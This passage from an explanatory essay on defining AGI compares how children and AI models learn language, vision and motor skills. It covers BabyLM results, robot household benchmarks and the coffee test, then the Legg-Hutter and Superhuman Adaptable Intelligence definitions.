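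GPT-BERT, a 2024 entry, has the best BLiMP scores in Bazin and colleagues' comparison, which covers entries through the 2025 competition. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and the combined answers of 20 adults score 96%. If every further tenfold increase in data added another five points, GPT-BERT would need 10 billion words to reach 96%, or 200 times what a five-year-old has heard.

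The average also hides some complete failures. To turn "The dog that is wet is barking" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front to get "Is the dog that is wet barking?" Moving the first one gives "Is the dog that wet is barking?", which is ungrammatical. The correct rule depends on the structure of the sentence, not on which "is" comes first. Researchers found that small models trained from scratch on up to 50 million words hardly did better than chance on questions like these, and that training on more words didn't help.

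Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children hear too little speech to work out such rules unless they are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Some researchers think language models show he is wrong, because they write well without a built-in grammar. Bazin and colleagues answer that models do this only after training on far more text than a person ever encounters. They add that the failure of small models doesn't prove Chomsky right either, since a better design might succeed.

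Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text, and giving a model the easy sentences first did not consistently help. A child who heard only encyclopedia articles would presumably learn language less well than one whose parents talked to her. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and models learn in different ways.

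However, few of the leading entries learned from data similar to what a child encounters every day. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the competition's first collections resembled what children hear or read, and speech directed at children made up about 10% of GPT-BERT's training text.

DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a Turkish news report, gives the view of Joshua Tenenbaum, one of Lake's co-authors, that current models are good at finding patterns but don't acquire common sense or an understanding of physical events and social relations as a baby does. Text alone may teach grammar better than it teaches the other things children learn.

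### Sixty-one hours through one child's eyes

SAYCam is a collection of recordings from cameras that three young children wore on their heads for about two hours a week, from the age of six months to about two and a half. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on part of the collection. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) reports that this part was 61 hours, all from one child.

The model received pictures from the video with a transcript of what adults said to the child. Training moved the model's internal codes for a picture and its accompanying words closer together and moved those for mismatched pairs apart. If a parent says "ball" in the garden, in the bath and on the stairs, the ball is the main thing those scenes share. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) recounts that the model learned to match words with objects and could apply some words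 to examples it hadn't seen.

That is good evidence that a machine can begin learning words without much built-in knowledge. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day gets about 8,800 hours of experience between six and thirty months, so the model had less than 1% of that. But the model had the advantage of a transcript, whereas a baby has to work out where one word stops and the next starts.

The model learned to name simple things such as a ball, but a two-year-old knows far more. Later work has used more footage. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data, covering all three children. EgoBabyVLM uses a newer collection with 863 hours of video. According to DonanımHaber, models did worse than expected on this footage, which is much messier than the picture collections developers normally use.

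More footage may not fix these models' most serious weakness, which is that they perform badly in new places. A toddler easily recognizes her father's hands the first time she visits a garage. But in *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), a model trained on SAYCam, which the three families filmed in four homes, did very poorly on video filmed by 923 people at 74 sites. One explanation is that the model had seen plenty of hands but couldn't find one among unfamiliar objects.

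The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objects that models and children learn too differently for such experiments to reveal anything about children. For instance, a model usually sees the footage many times in shuffled order, while the child saw it once, as it happened. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about how children learn, but it does less to weaken the conclusion that matters for AGI, which is that some words can be learned from very little data.

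### Can models see as well as a six-year-old?

Commercial models have trouble with some tasks in children's puzzle books, even though their developers can use as many pictures as they like. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 388 such tasks, including following a tangled line to its end, finding two identical pictures and counting stacked blocks when some are hidden.

| Who took the full test, January 2026 | Score |
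|---|---|
| Adults with a university degree | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% |

On counting blocks, the adults scored 100% and the best model 20.5%. Twenty children at each of the ages three, six, ten and twelve took a shorter, 20-question version of the test. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds.

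Headlines such as The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* slightly overstated the result, because the best model beat the toddlers. The comparison with six-year-olds is rough, because a difference of 20 percentage points on a 20-question test is only four questions, and all the children came from one school.

Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they lose details when they turn pictures into words. In one puzzle, lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three colored bins. A person follows each line by eye. Gemini described the route in words ("curves down", "goes left"), switched lines at a crossing and sent the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. But putting the route into words can't be the whole problem, because models that answer by drawing don't have to do that, and the three that the researchers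 tested on a related set of puzzles solved none of the mazes.

All the models in the table now have successors. The Russian news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (October 2026) described a newer test from Scale AI's research arm and the startup Elorian. It has 522 questions that people answer at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or who in a room is really in charge. People scored 93.1%, compared with 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 44.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. The testers traced 94% of the wrong answers to missed visual details and 5% to bad reasoning, and giving models more reasoning time didn't help.

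No children took that test, and toddlers wouldn't be expected to judge who has authority in a room. But the result means that Astra, which learned the ARC-AGI-3 games so efficiently, was still well behind ordinary adults at understanding what it saw. Astra receives those games as numbers, so they may require little of the vision that the new test measures.

### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that children only seem to learn from little data because people forget to count what they see. In a version of the estimate from 2024, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and her two optic nerves have about 2 million fibers that each carry 10 bytes a second:

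16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibers × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun estimated that the largest language models were trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, so the child had received about 50 times as much data.

The estimate of 11 waking hours a day is reasonable, but 10 bytes a second per fiber is probably too high. In 2006 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used recordings from guinea pig retinas to estimate that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Divided among a million fibers, that is 1.25 bytes a second each, and LeCun later used 1 byte. At 1.25 bytes, the child's total falls to about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Training sets for models have also grown. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, come to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child receives a little over twice as much data.

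Counting bytes is a crude way to compare the two. A child who looks at the same wall for a minute receives over 100 million bytes and learns almost nothing new from most of them. LeCun sees this repetition as useful because a learner can practice predicting what it will see next. But children who are blind from birth get none of these bytes and still learn to talk and reason. LeCun is right that 50 million words is a small part of what a child takes in, but his estimate doesn't show that vision is why those words are enough.

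### Did evolution do the training?

Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the child's brain. If that counts as part of the child's training, it may be unfair to count only the data a child receives after birth. Chollet's measure accounts for this by treating inborn knowledge as priors, which lower a learner's score.

SciTechDaily's *New Brain Scans Reveal Hidden Intelligence in Babies* (2026) describes a Trinity College Dublin study that enrolled 130 two-month-olds and scanned their brains while they looked at pictures of objects such as cats, trees and shopping carts. Their patterns of brain activity already reflected each object's category. Babies can't have evolved to recognize shopping carts, but they may have evolved a visual system that sorts objects easily. They could also have learned to sort them, since a baby who is awake for eight hours a day has had nearly 500 hours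 of visual experience by that age, about eight times the hours of video that Vong's model received.

Evolution can have passed on only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. A large language model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes. Genes therefore can't store nearly as many facts as a trained model, but they could still contain a very good way of learning and some ready-made skills. A foal can walk within hours of birth, so a short set of instructions can evidently produce a lot of ability.

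If that is right, evolution's contribution is more like the design of a learning system than like training data. The evolution argument is then a weak excuse for how much data today's models need. It would explain why children learn efficiently, but the models would still be inefficient, and engineers might be able to build the same advantages into a machine.

### Learning within a session

The count of training words leaves out what a model learns from its context. If someone tells a chatbot that a "dax" is a mug with two handles, the chatbot can use the word correctly in its next sentence.

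Some people conclude that training a model corresponds to evolution and childhood together, and that an adult learning something new should be compared to a model learning within its context. By that comparison the best models do very well, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. Although its training was extremely inefficient, the trained model learns quickly, at least in some areas.

The comparison fails in two ways. The model loses the new word when the session ends unless the word is saved in notes. Quick learning in context also depends on what the model learned in training. A model that can't perceive which line goes where probably won't learn to from a few solved mazes.

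### Touching, asking and being answered

Babies also influence what they experience. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes how the psychologist Chen Yu, at the University of Texas at Austin, studies the way babies and their parents interact. Yu puts eye trackers on them while they play in a laboratory fitted out as an apartment, with nearly 30 cameras in the walls and ceiling. Yeniçağ's *En gelişmiş yapay zekâlar bile öğrenmede bir bebeğin gerisinde kalıyor* reports that babies follow a parent's gaze and gestures, and that they see, hear and touch an object at the same time. A child can turn over a cup to find out what is inside, but a model trained on her head-camera video depends on her to do it.

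The classic evidence that a learner's own movement matters is a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except when they were in a carousel. There, one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements normally by sight.

For language, the evidence is more mixed. Among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, adults rarely speak directly to young children, who learn the language anyway. Studies of children learning English, by contrast, have found that speech addressed to the child helps and overheard speech does little. Attempts to make small language models more interactive haven't settled the question either. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning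 inspired by child development was enough to make a small model communicative.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Engineers could repeat the kitten experiment with machines. One system would control a camera and a hand in a playroom, while an identical system trained on a recording of the first one's sensory input. If the active system learned much faster, choosing their own experience would explain much of children's efficiency. If the two did equally well, interaction would matter less than people think. Removing touch or sound from the recording would show how much each sense contributes.

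Researchers could test the evolution explanation by training a model on the same 61 hours with and without a few built-in candidate instincts, such as the expectation that objects continue to exist when out of sight. DonanımHaber reports that Michael Frank's group at Stanford has tried something related this year, with a new type of model that learns more about causes and events from children's recordings. A large gain from a small amount of built-in structure would suggest that evolution supplied something similar. Brain scans in the first days of life would also help, because newborns have had little time to learn.

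Learning within a session needs a different test. Children and models could each get three examples of an invented animal and its invented name, then try to pick it out in an unfamiliar setting. A week later, the testers would test them again and add recordings of the animal's call. This would measure several parts of human-like learning. A model could use saved notes if it wrote them itself.

### Does a slow education matter?

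Needing a lot of training data is a smaller problem where text is plentiful, as with English prose or common programming languages, because a model mostly has to learn these only once and every copy then has the same skill. It matters much more where data is scarce. A child in South Africa learns isiXhosa about as easily as a child in London learns English, but BabyBabelLM notes that research on small models in isiXhosa has run into a lack of suitable text. Data is also scarce for a rare disease or a machine that only one factory uses. A model can partly make up for this by applying what it learned elsewhere, and the better it does so, the less new data it needs.

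Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, sets a stricter standard. Musser quotes his view that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. This is a reasonable goal for engineers but an odd requirement for AGI. A woman who took twice as long as her classmates to finish school but now learns new jobs faster than any of them is a fast learner. By the same reasoning, the trillions of words Astra was trained on don't rule it out as AGI under the learning-based definition. Its score of 53.6% on questions that people answer at a glance is a bigger obstacle, because that definition covers everything people can learn, and all that training hasn't yet produced this skill.

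## Motor intelligence: a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen

A model that can't predict whether a car will fit between two parked ones may also have trouble fitting a cup under a coffee machine. In a 2007 interview, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee there. Two years later, according to Foresight's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant in an AGI workshop turned his remark into a test. Adams and colleagues adopted the test as a milestone toward human-level AGI. Wozniak has also challenged inventors to build a robot that can make coffee in his own house, according to Assembly Magazine.

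### What the coffee test requires

The robot starts outside the front door of an ordinary home. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot knocks, explains why it has come and goes in when invited. It then has to find the kitchen, make coffee the way the householder likes it and serve it in another room. It may ask her questions, but nobody may help it physically.

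Finding things is hard because people may keep them in unexpected places, such as coffee in the freezer. If the householder points and says "it's in that cabinet", the robot has to see which cabinet she means. It also needs a plan that suits the equipment. Adams and colleagues note that a drip pot still works without its top, but a percolator doesn't. The robot then has to pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup while avoiding a cat on the floor.

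The robot will also make mistakes, and its success depends heavily on whether it notices them. Suppose making coffee takes ten steps and the robot gets each one right 80% of the time. If any mistake ends the attempt, it succeeds 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. If it notices every mistake and can retry each step once, its success rate per step rises to 96%. It then makes the coffee 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, of the time, without being any more dexterous. Some mistakes don't allow a second try, though, such as dropping a mug and breaking it.

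Adams and colleagues estimate that a ten-year-old could pass the test in the vast majority of homes after a week of watching and practicing in several of them. They also consider the test extremely difficult to cheat on. As the workshop participant pointed out, anyone who only wanted coffee would build a coffeemaker into the robot, so making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen makes economic sense only if the robot can learn other chores too.

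That argument is weaker now that companies train robots on recordings of people doing chores. A company with enough money could record coffee-making in a thousand kitchens, and its robot might then pass the test but be unable to iron. A tester could guard against this by choosing the chore only after the robot has arrived.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described what is now called Moravec's paradox: it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around.

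Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the human brain are very good at both and work without our noticing. He thought abstract reasoning might be less than 100,000 years old, which would explain why people are slow at it and find it tiring. Reaching for a cup feels easy because the brain solves a difficult problem outside our awareness, and engineers who want a robot to do the same have to solve that problem themselves.

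This explains well why people misjudge what is difficult, but it is a less reliable guide to what machines will learn last. Vision is much older than writing, yet software could recognize faces long before it could write a decent essay. The paradox also leaves out tasks hard for both people and machines, such as predicting next year's share prices.

Another explanation is a lack of data. People have published trillions of words, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard they squeeze a jar while opening it. If that is holding robots back, they should improve as companies collect more data. Physical Intelligence, a robotics startup, put Moravec's paradox in the title of a December 2025 post about very difficult handling tasks, such as making a peanut butter sandwich, that its latest model could do after further training.

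### How a robot model turns pictures into movement

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and produce movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Physical Intelligence built from a model already trained on web images and text. The resulting model receives images from cameras on the robot's body and wrists, the joint positions, and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink".

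The model first writes the next small step, such as "pick up the plate". A smaller network inside it then works out the movement by starting with random numbers and adjusting them several times until they form a plausible sequence of positions for the arms, grippers and wheels. The robot receives new target positions 50 times a second. The company's later model, π0.7, plans 50 positions at a time, or one second of movement on most of its robots, but the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before it looks again. If the plate slips, the robot can react within about half a second.

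Most of the training is imitation. A person operates a robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that the movements it produces are more like the recorded ones. For π0.5, the company used recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. They total about 400 hours, which is about as long as a child is awake in five weeks.

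In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, including pictures from the web and data from robots fixed to tables. When Black and colleagues left out the data from other kinds of robots, the model became significantly worse at housework. When they left out the web data, it got worse at following instructions about kinds of objects the robots had never handled.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, also trained the model on recordings of clumsy and failed attempts, which developers often throw away. They labeled the recordings with the robot's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so that they could ask the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. With these labels, the model got better at folding laundry as they added recordings, even though the recordings' average quality fell. Extra recordings could make the model worse if it was trained without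 the labels. A separate model can draw the scene as it should look a few seconds later, for example with the fridge door open. Such a picture can show how to grip the handle, which is hard to put into words.

### Tests in homes the robot hadn't seen

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials for each task. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%. They report that the robot succeeded consistently on tasks that often took two to five minutes.

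They also used mock homes to compare versions of the model trained on data from between 3 and 104 locations. Scores generally rose with the number of locations, and the version with 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. For simple tidying, about a hundred homes seem to be enough to prepare a robot for a new one, if it is also trained on the data from other robots and the web.

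Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions, such as tidying objects away or wiping up a spill. They report a high success rate. Earlier models often ignored an instruction and did what they had usually done in similar scenes. To check for this, the researchers asked π0.7 to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin, and it did much better than its predecessors. Across all their experiments, success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

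The robot had more trouble with an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that when the robot was asked to load a sweet potato into one, it made a few false starts and didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the task step by step. After several such sessions, engineers trained a planning model on the spoken instructions, and the robot could then do the task about as well without the coach. Nobody had to operate its arms to teach it the task, which is closer to how a parent teaches a child than anything else in these tests.

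It is less clear how new the task was. The company searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related data from another laboratory. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that there is too much training data to say for certain which tasks it doesn't include.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, released in March 2025, learned from thousands of hours of demonstrations by people operating robots remotely. After further training on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations per task, it succeeded 79% of the time on average at six long tasks, and every time at packing a lunch box. With at most 100 demonstrations per task, it succeeded more than 70% of the time at seven of eight shorter tasks. These figures mainly measure how well the model learns a chosen task, since it had practiced each one.

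All of these results come from companies that picked the tasks, ran the robots and scored their own products. Independent tests are rare, partly because running a robot benchmark is expensive, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an earlier Physical Intelligence model in more than 300 trials on their own robot. The model succeeded 20% to 50% of the time on simple tasks, well below the company's figures for π0.7, though the model and tasks were different. Outside tests may become more common, because Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to other robot owners in October 2026.

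### The BEHAVIOR household challenge

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, every team attempts the same household activities, though only in simulation. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes this year's edition, which has 100 activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The simulated robot has two arms, wheels and three cameras. Teams receive 200 demonstrations of each activity, about 1,950 hours in total. For each activity, the robot gets one and a half times the human operators' average time.

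The main score gives partial credit for each goal the robot achieves, which can make a robot look more useful than it is. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes the second-placed entry, which earned about 90% of the credit for putting away toys but finished the job only 40% to 50% of the time.

In 2025 the winning team earned 26% of the available credit on 50 activities with a system based on π0.5, according to Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*. In November 2026, *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reported 62% on the same 50 activities, with complete success in 41.4% of 500 attempts. This result was self-measured on the public test cases, so it deserves less trust than a score on hidden ones, but it would still be a big improvement in a year. Performance was very uneven across the 100 activities. For example, the robot cooked a brisket in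 seven of ten attempts but never cleaned a patio successfully.

*RoboHarness* (2026) instead has a general-purpose model control the robot through a harness, and claims in its title that this outperforms models built for robots. However, a person wrote a procedure for each of the ten BEHAVIOR activities in its sample and put it in the model's instructions. The model therefore didn't have to do all the planning, which is one of the hardest parts of the coffee test.

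Even without written procedures, teams get nearly 20 hours of demonstrations for each activity. A ten-year-old who has seen someone chop an onion a few times can usually attempt it. Under the learning-based definition of AGI, needing this much instruction is a serious weakness, even if the robot eventually chops onions as well as the child.

### How close a robot has come to making the coffee

Robots can already do several parts of the test. After training on the task, π0.7 can make a double espresso, which involves dispensing and tamping the coffee grounds, locking the filter holder into the machine, and placing the cup on a saucer. It can also push down the plunger of a French press, although the company collected no recordings of robots doing this. In January 2024 another company, Figure, released a video in which its humanoid robot, after ten hours of training, put a pod into a coffee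 machine and pressed the button.

None of these trials was the coffee test itself. Ai and colleagues tested unfamiliar kitchens and the espresso machine separately, whereas the coffee test would require a robot to find the coffee and use an unfamiliar machine in an unfamiliar kitchen. The householder could tell the robot where the filters are, but nobody could guide it through steps such as "now open the lid", because a robot that needed such instructions would save her little effort.

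The conversation at the door is probably the easiest part now, although in 2012 Adams and colleagues listed understanding speech among the abilities robots lacked. A robot may soon pass once, in a tidy kitchen with a pod machine. Passing in most homes, as a ten-year-old could, is much harder, because a robot that succeeds 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks would fail many times during the visit.

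### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has argued since the 1980s that researchers should start with sensing and movement and build intelligence up from there. He complained that programmers often did the hardest part themselves. A program given the statement "the chair is under the bananas" can easily work out how a monkey might reach them. But someone has already looked at the room, recognized the chair and decided that its position matters, all of which a robot has to do for itself.

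In 2023, Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test" that compares an artificial animal with a real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They argue that people share most of their abilities with other animals, and that once AI can match those abilities, human intelligence may be a fairly small step away. Evolution may have followed that order, but engineers needn't, since they built language models that can write software and prove theorems without first matching the abilities of other animals.

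Yujia Peng and colleagues in Beijing have proposed the Tong Test, which sets five requirements for AGI. A system must have a body, handle an unlimited range of tasks, set its own tasks, understand causes and have values that fit with people's. The body can be virtual, so a system could pass without a physical robot, but it must act in a world and face the consequences of its actions.

Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, leave motor skill out of their ten-ability test because the test is meant to measure the mind. If intelligence depended on physical performance, installing a model in a better robot would make the model more intelligent.

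Paralysis is the best evidence for this view. After a stroke in 1995, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little except his left eyelid, but he was obviously still intelligent, and he dictated a book by blinking. He had already spent four decades using his body to learn about the world. But children with one form of spinal muscular atrophy never learn to walk, and they generally score in the normal range on intelligence tests. Their case shows that someone can become intelligent with very limited movement. It doesn't show that a mind could develop with no body at all, because these children can usually still see, touch and use their hands a little.

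Paralysis can also leave the ability to control a body largely intact. In 2012 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported on a woman who had lost the use of her arms and legs in a stroke almost 15 years earlier. Using a sensor implanted in her brain, she steered a robot arm to pick up a bottle of coffee and drank from it in four out of six attempts, so her brain could still plan a reach. If motor intelligence is partly in the mind, that is a reason to include it in a test meant to measure the mind.

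### Putting a person at the controls

If a robot keeps dropping cups but a person operating it remotely carries them safely, the grippers are good enough and the software is at fault. This comparison would answer the worry that a motor test only measures machinery, provided that people do better with the same robots.

In BEHAVIOR, people controlled the simulated robot's wheels, torso, arms and grippers to record 200 demonstrations of each activity, so its body is evidently capable of all of them. The best result on the first 50 activities still leaves more than half of the attempts incomplete. But we can't tell from a collection of good demonstrations how often the operators failed, and simulated grippers don't wear out as real ones do.

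The evidence from real robots is more mixed. The Queensland Brain Institute says physical limitations aren't the issue and points to Boston Dynamics' agile Atlas robot, but an agile robot can still have fingers too clumsy to open a bag of coffee. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried 1X's household robot Neo in October 2025, a remote operator controlling it needed more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. Neo could physically do these chores, but much more slowly than a person doing them by hand.

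The most direct comparison comes from Ai and colleagues, who used a pair of heavy industrial arms that had never folded laundry. They recruited ten of their most experienced operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots and had folded shirts with a smaller one. Each operator made three attempts without practicing first. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. (30 attempts can't give exactly 80.6%, so one of the reported figures is probably slightly off.)

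The human operators and the model both failed at this task about one time in five, which would make sense if the awkward arms were holding both of them back. The operators got slightly further on average, completing 91% of the task compared with 86% for the model. They would probably have improved by their twentieth shirt, whereas the model's weights don't change until someone retrains it. The study covered only the first few attempts, so it doesn't show which would have learned faster.

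### The missing sense of touch

In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that robots won't become dexterous by learning from videos, because a video doesn't record what the hand feels. He notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors of the most sensitive kind. He also describes an experiment in which a woman lit a match easily, then took about four times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips.

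His description fits the models in these tests. π0.7 receives camera images and joint positions but no touch-sensor readings, and the robot in BEHAVIOR also relies on cameras and joint positions. Without touch sensing, a robot can't feel how hard it is pressing, so an instruction to press harder is of little use.

The remote operators' success partly answers Brooks. They couldn't feel the shirt with their own fingers, but they still folded it most of the time. People can sometimes rely on sight in place of touch for much longer. Ian Waterman, an English butcher, lost his sense of touch and body position below the neck at 19, and taught himself to walk again by watching his limbs. But he and the operators had years of earlier experience with touch, so they already knew how cloth behaves when someone pulls it. A robot trained only on video would have to learn that from images.

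Touch is therefore probably unnecessary for many household chores but important for learning new ones quickly, and for fiddly jobs such as separating two paper coffee filters. Engineers could test this by training robots that differ only in whether they have touch sensors on the same demonstrations. If the robots with touch needed far fewer demonstrations, Brooks would be right about the missing data.

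### A fairer motor test

Work-based definitions of AGI differ on whether physical jobs count. The learning-based definition covers every skill a person can acquire, so it presumably includes learning to use a body. This doesn't imply that an AGI must have a body.

A fair test would have an AI system and a person each control the same unfamiliar robot for a day, then compare how much they improved. Both would have to use the same cameras, and weak motors would limit both equally. A paralyzed person with a suitable implant could take part. The shirt-folding study came close to this test, but it ended at the point where learning would have begun.

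## Adaptability without the human model: LeCun's alternative to AGI

Comparing how a person and an AI system learn to control the same robot still makes the person the standard. Yann LeCun thinks intelligence should be measured by learning, but not against people. In a talk covered by Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*, he said he hated the term AGI because people are highly specialized, and suggested "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead. In February 2026, he and three colleagues proposed "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI). Other researchers had tried to define intelligence without reference to people almost twenty years earlier.

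### Measuring intelligence in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if she is right. With fair coins she should always guess one head, but an intelligent player will notice if the coins are biased and change her guess.

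Their formula adds up the agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for all μ in E

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance, and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
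- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Suppose a simple environment takes 3 bits to describe and a complicated one takes 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complicated one scores about 0.11. A specialist that earns 1.0 in the complicated environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. This is why the chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher.

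Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but few people would choose that answer.

Like Chollet's formula, Υ cannot be calculated exactly. No general method finds the shortest program, because there is no sure way to tell whether a long-running candidate will ever stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore estimated Υ by running agents on a sample of environments.

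The formula doesn't treat people as a special case. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in very simple environments but don't know how a person would do in others, because much of the brain processes information from the human senses. They wonder whether some learning programs might score higher than people.

The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, which is small for reasonable languages. But a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Bennett (2025), in _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_, points out that the right choice of language can give any agent the best possible score.

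Some researchers reject the preference for simplicity itself, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does. This preference produces an odd ranking of tasks. A game that rewards an agent for alternating between two buttons counts for far more than running a hospital, because the game is easier to describe.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, classify existing definitions of AGI by whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that does important human tasks, while Chollet's measure concerns learning.

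They then set three criteria. A definition must be feasible, so that someone could in theory build what it describes. It must be consistent, so a definition that claims to be general can't stop at what people do. It must also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They find that the best-known definitions each fail at least one:

| Definition | Criterion it fails | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
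| Legg and Hutter's | Feasible | No finite system could be good at so many tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' | Consistent | Human abilities aren't general |
| Chollet's | Consistent | He admits that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense" |
| OpenAI's | Assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

In place of AGI, LeCun and his coauthors propose a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and also to do useful tasks people can't. It needn't start with any of these skills, and they would measure it by how quickly it learns new ones. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they don't call their system general and don't want to benchmark progress against people.

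The consistency objection is mostly about the word "general". A general practitioner doesn't perform brain surgery, yet people don't consider the title contradictory. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field, which is fair, but the field could change the name and keep the test. Their objection to Legg and Hutter is also weaker than it looks, because a scale can still rank systems even if no machine can reach the highest possible universal intelligence.

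The paper also argues that fast adaptation calls for world models, which predict the consequences of actions so that a system can plan before it acts, and that language models are unreliable over long tasks because their errors accumulate. But a model that notices its errors can often correct them, as a robot making coffee can. The rules that GPT-6 Astra wrote down for the ARC-AGI-3 games also served much the same purpose as a world model.

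### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues use chess to argue that human ability is specialized. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best player ever, yet a program that plays much better isn't particularly hard to write. They conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only compared with other people. LeCun said on a podcast that people play badly because they lack the memory and speed to search through enough possible moves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people seem general to themselves only because they can't notice the problems they can't imagine.

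The chess example shows that the limit on human skill is low, but not that humans can learn only a narrow range of skills. Carlsen could learn bridge, Spanish or plumbing, while the program that beats him at chess could learn none of them.

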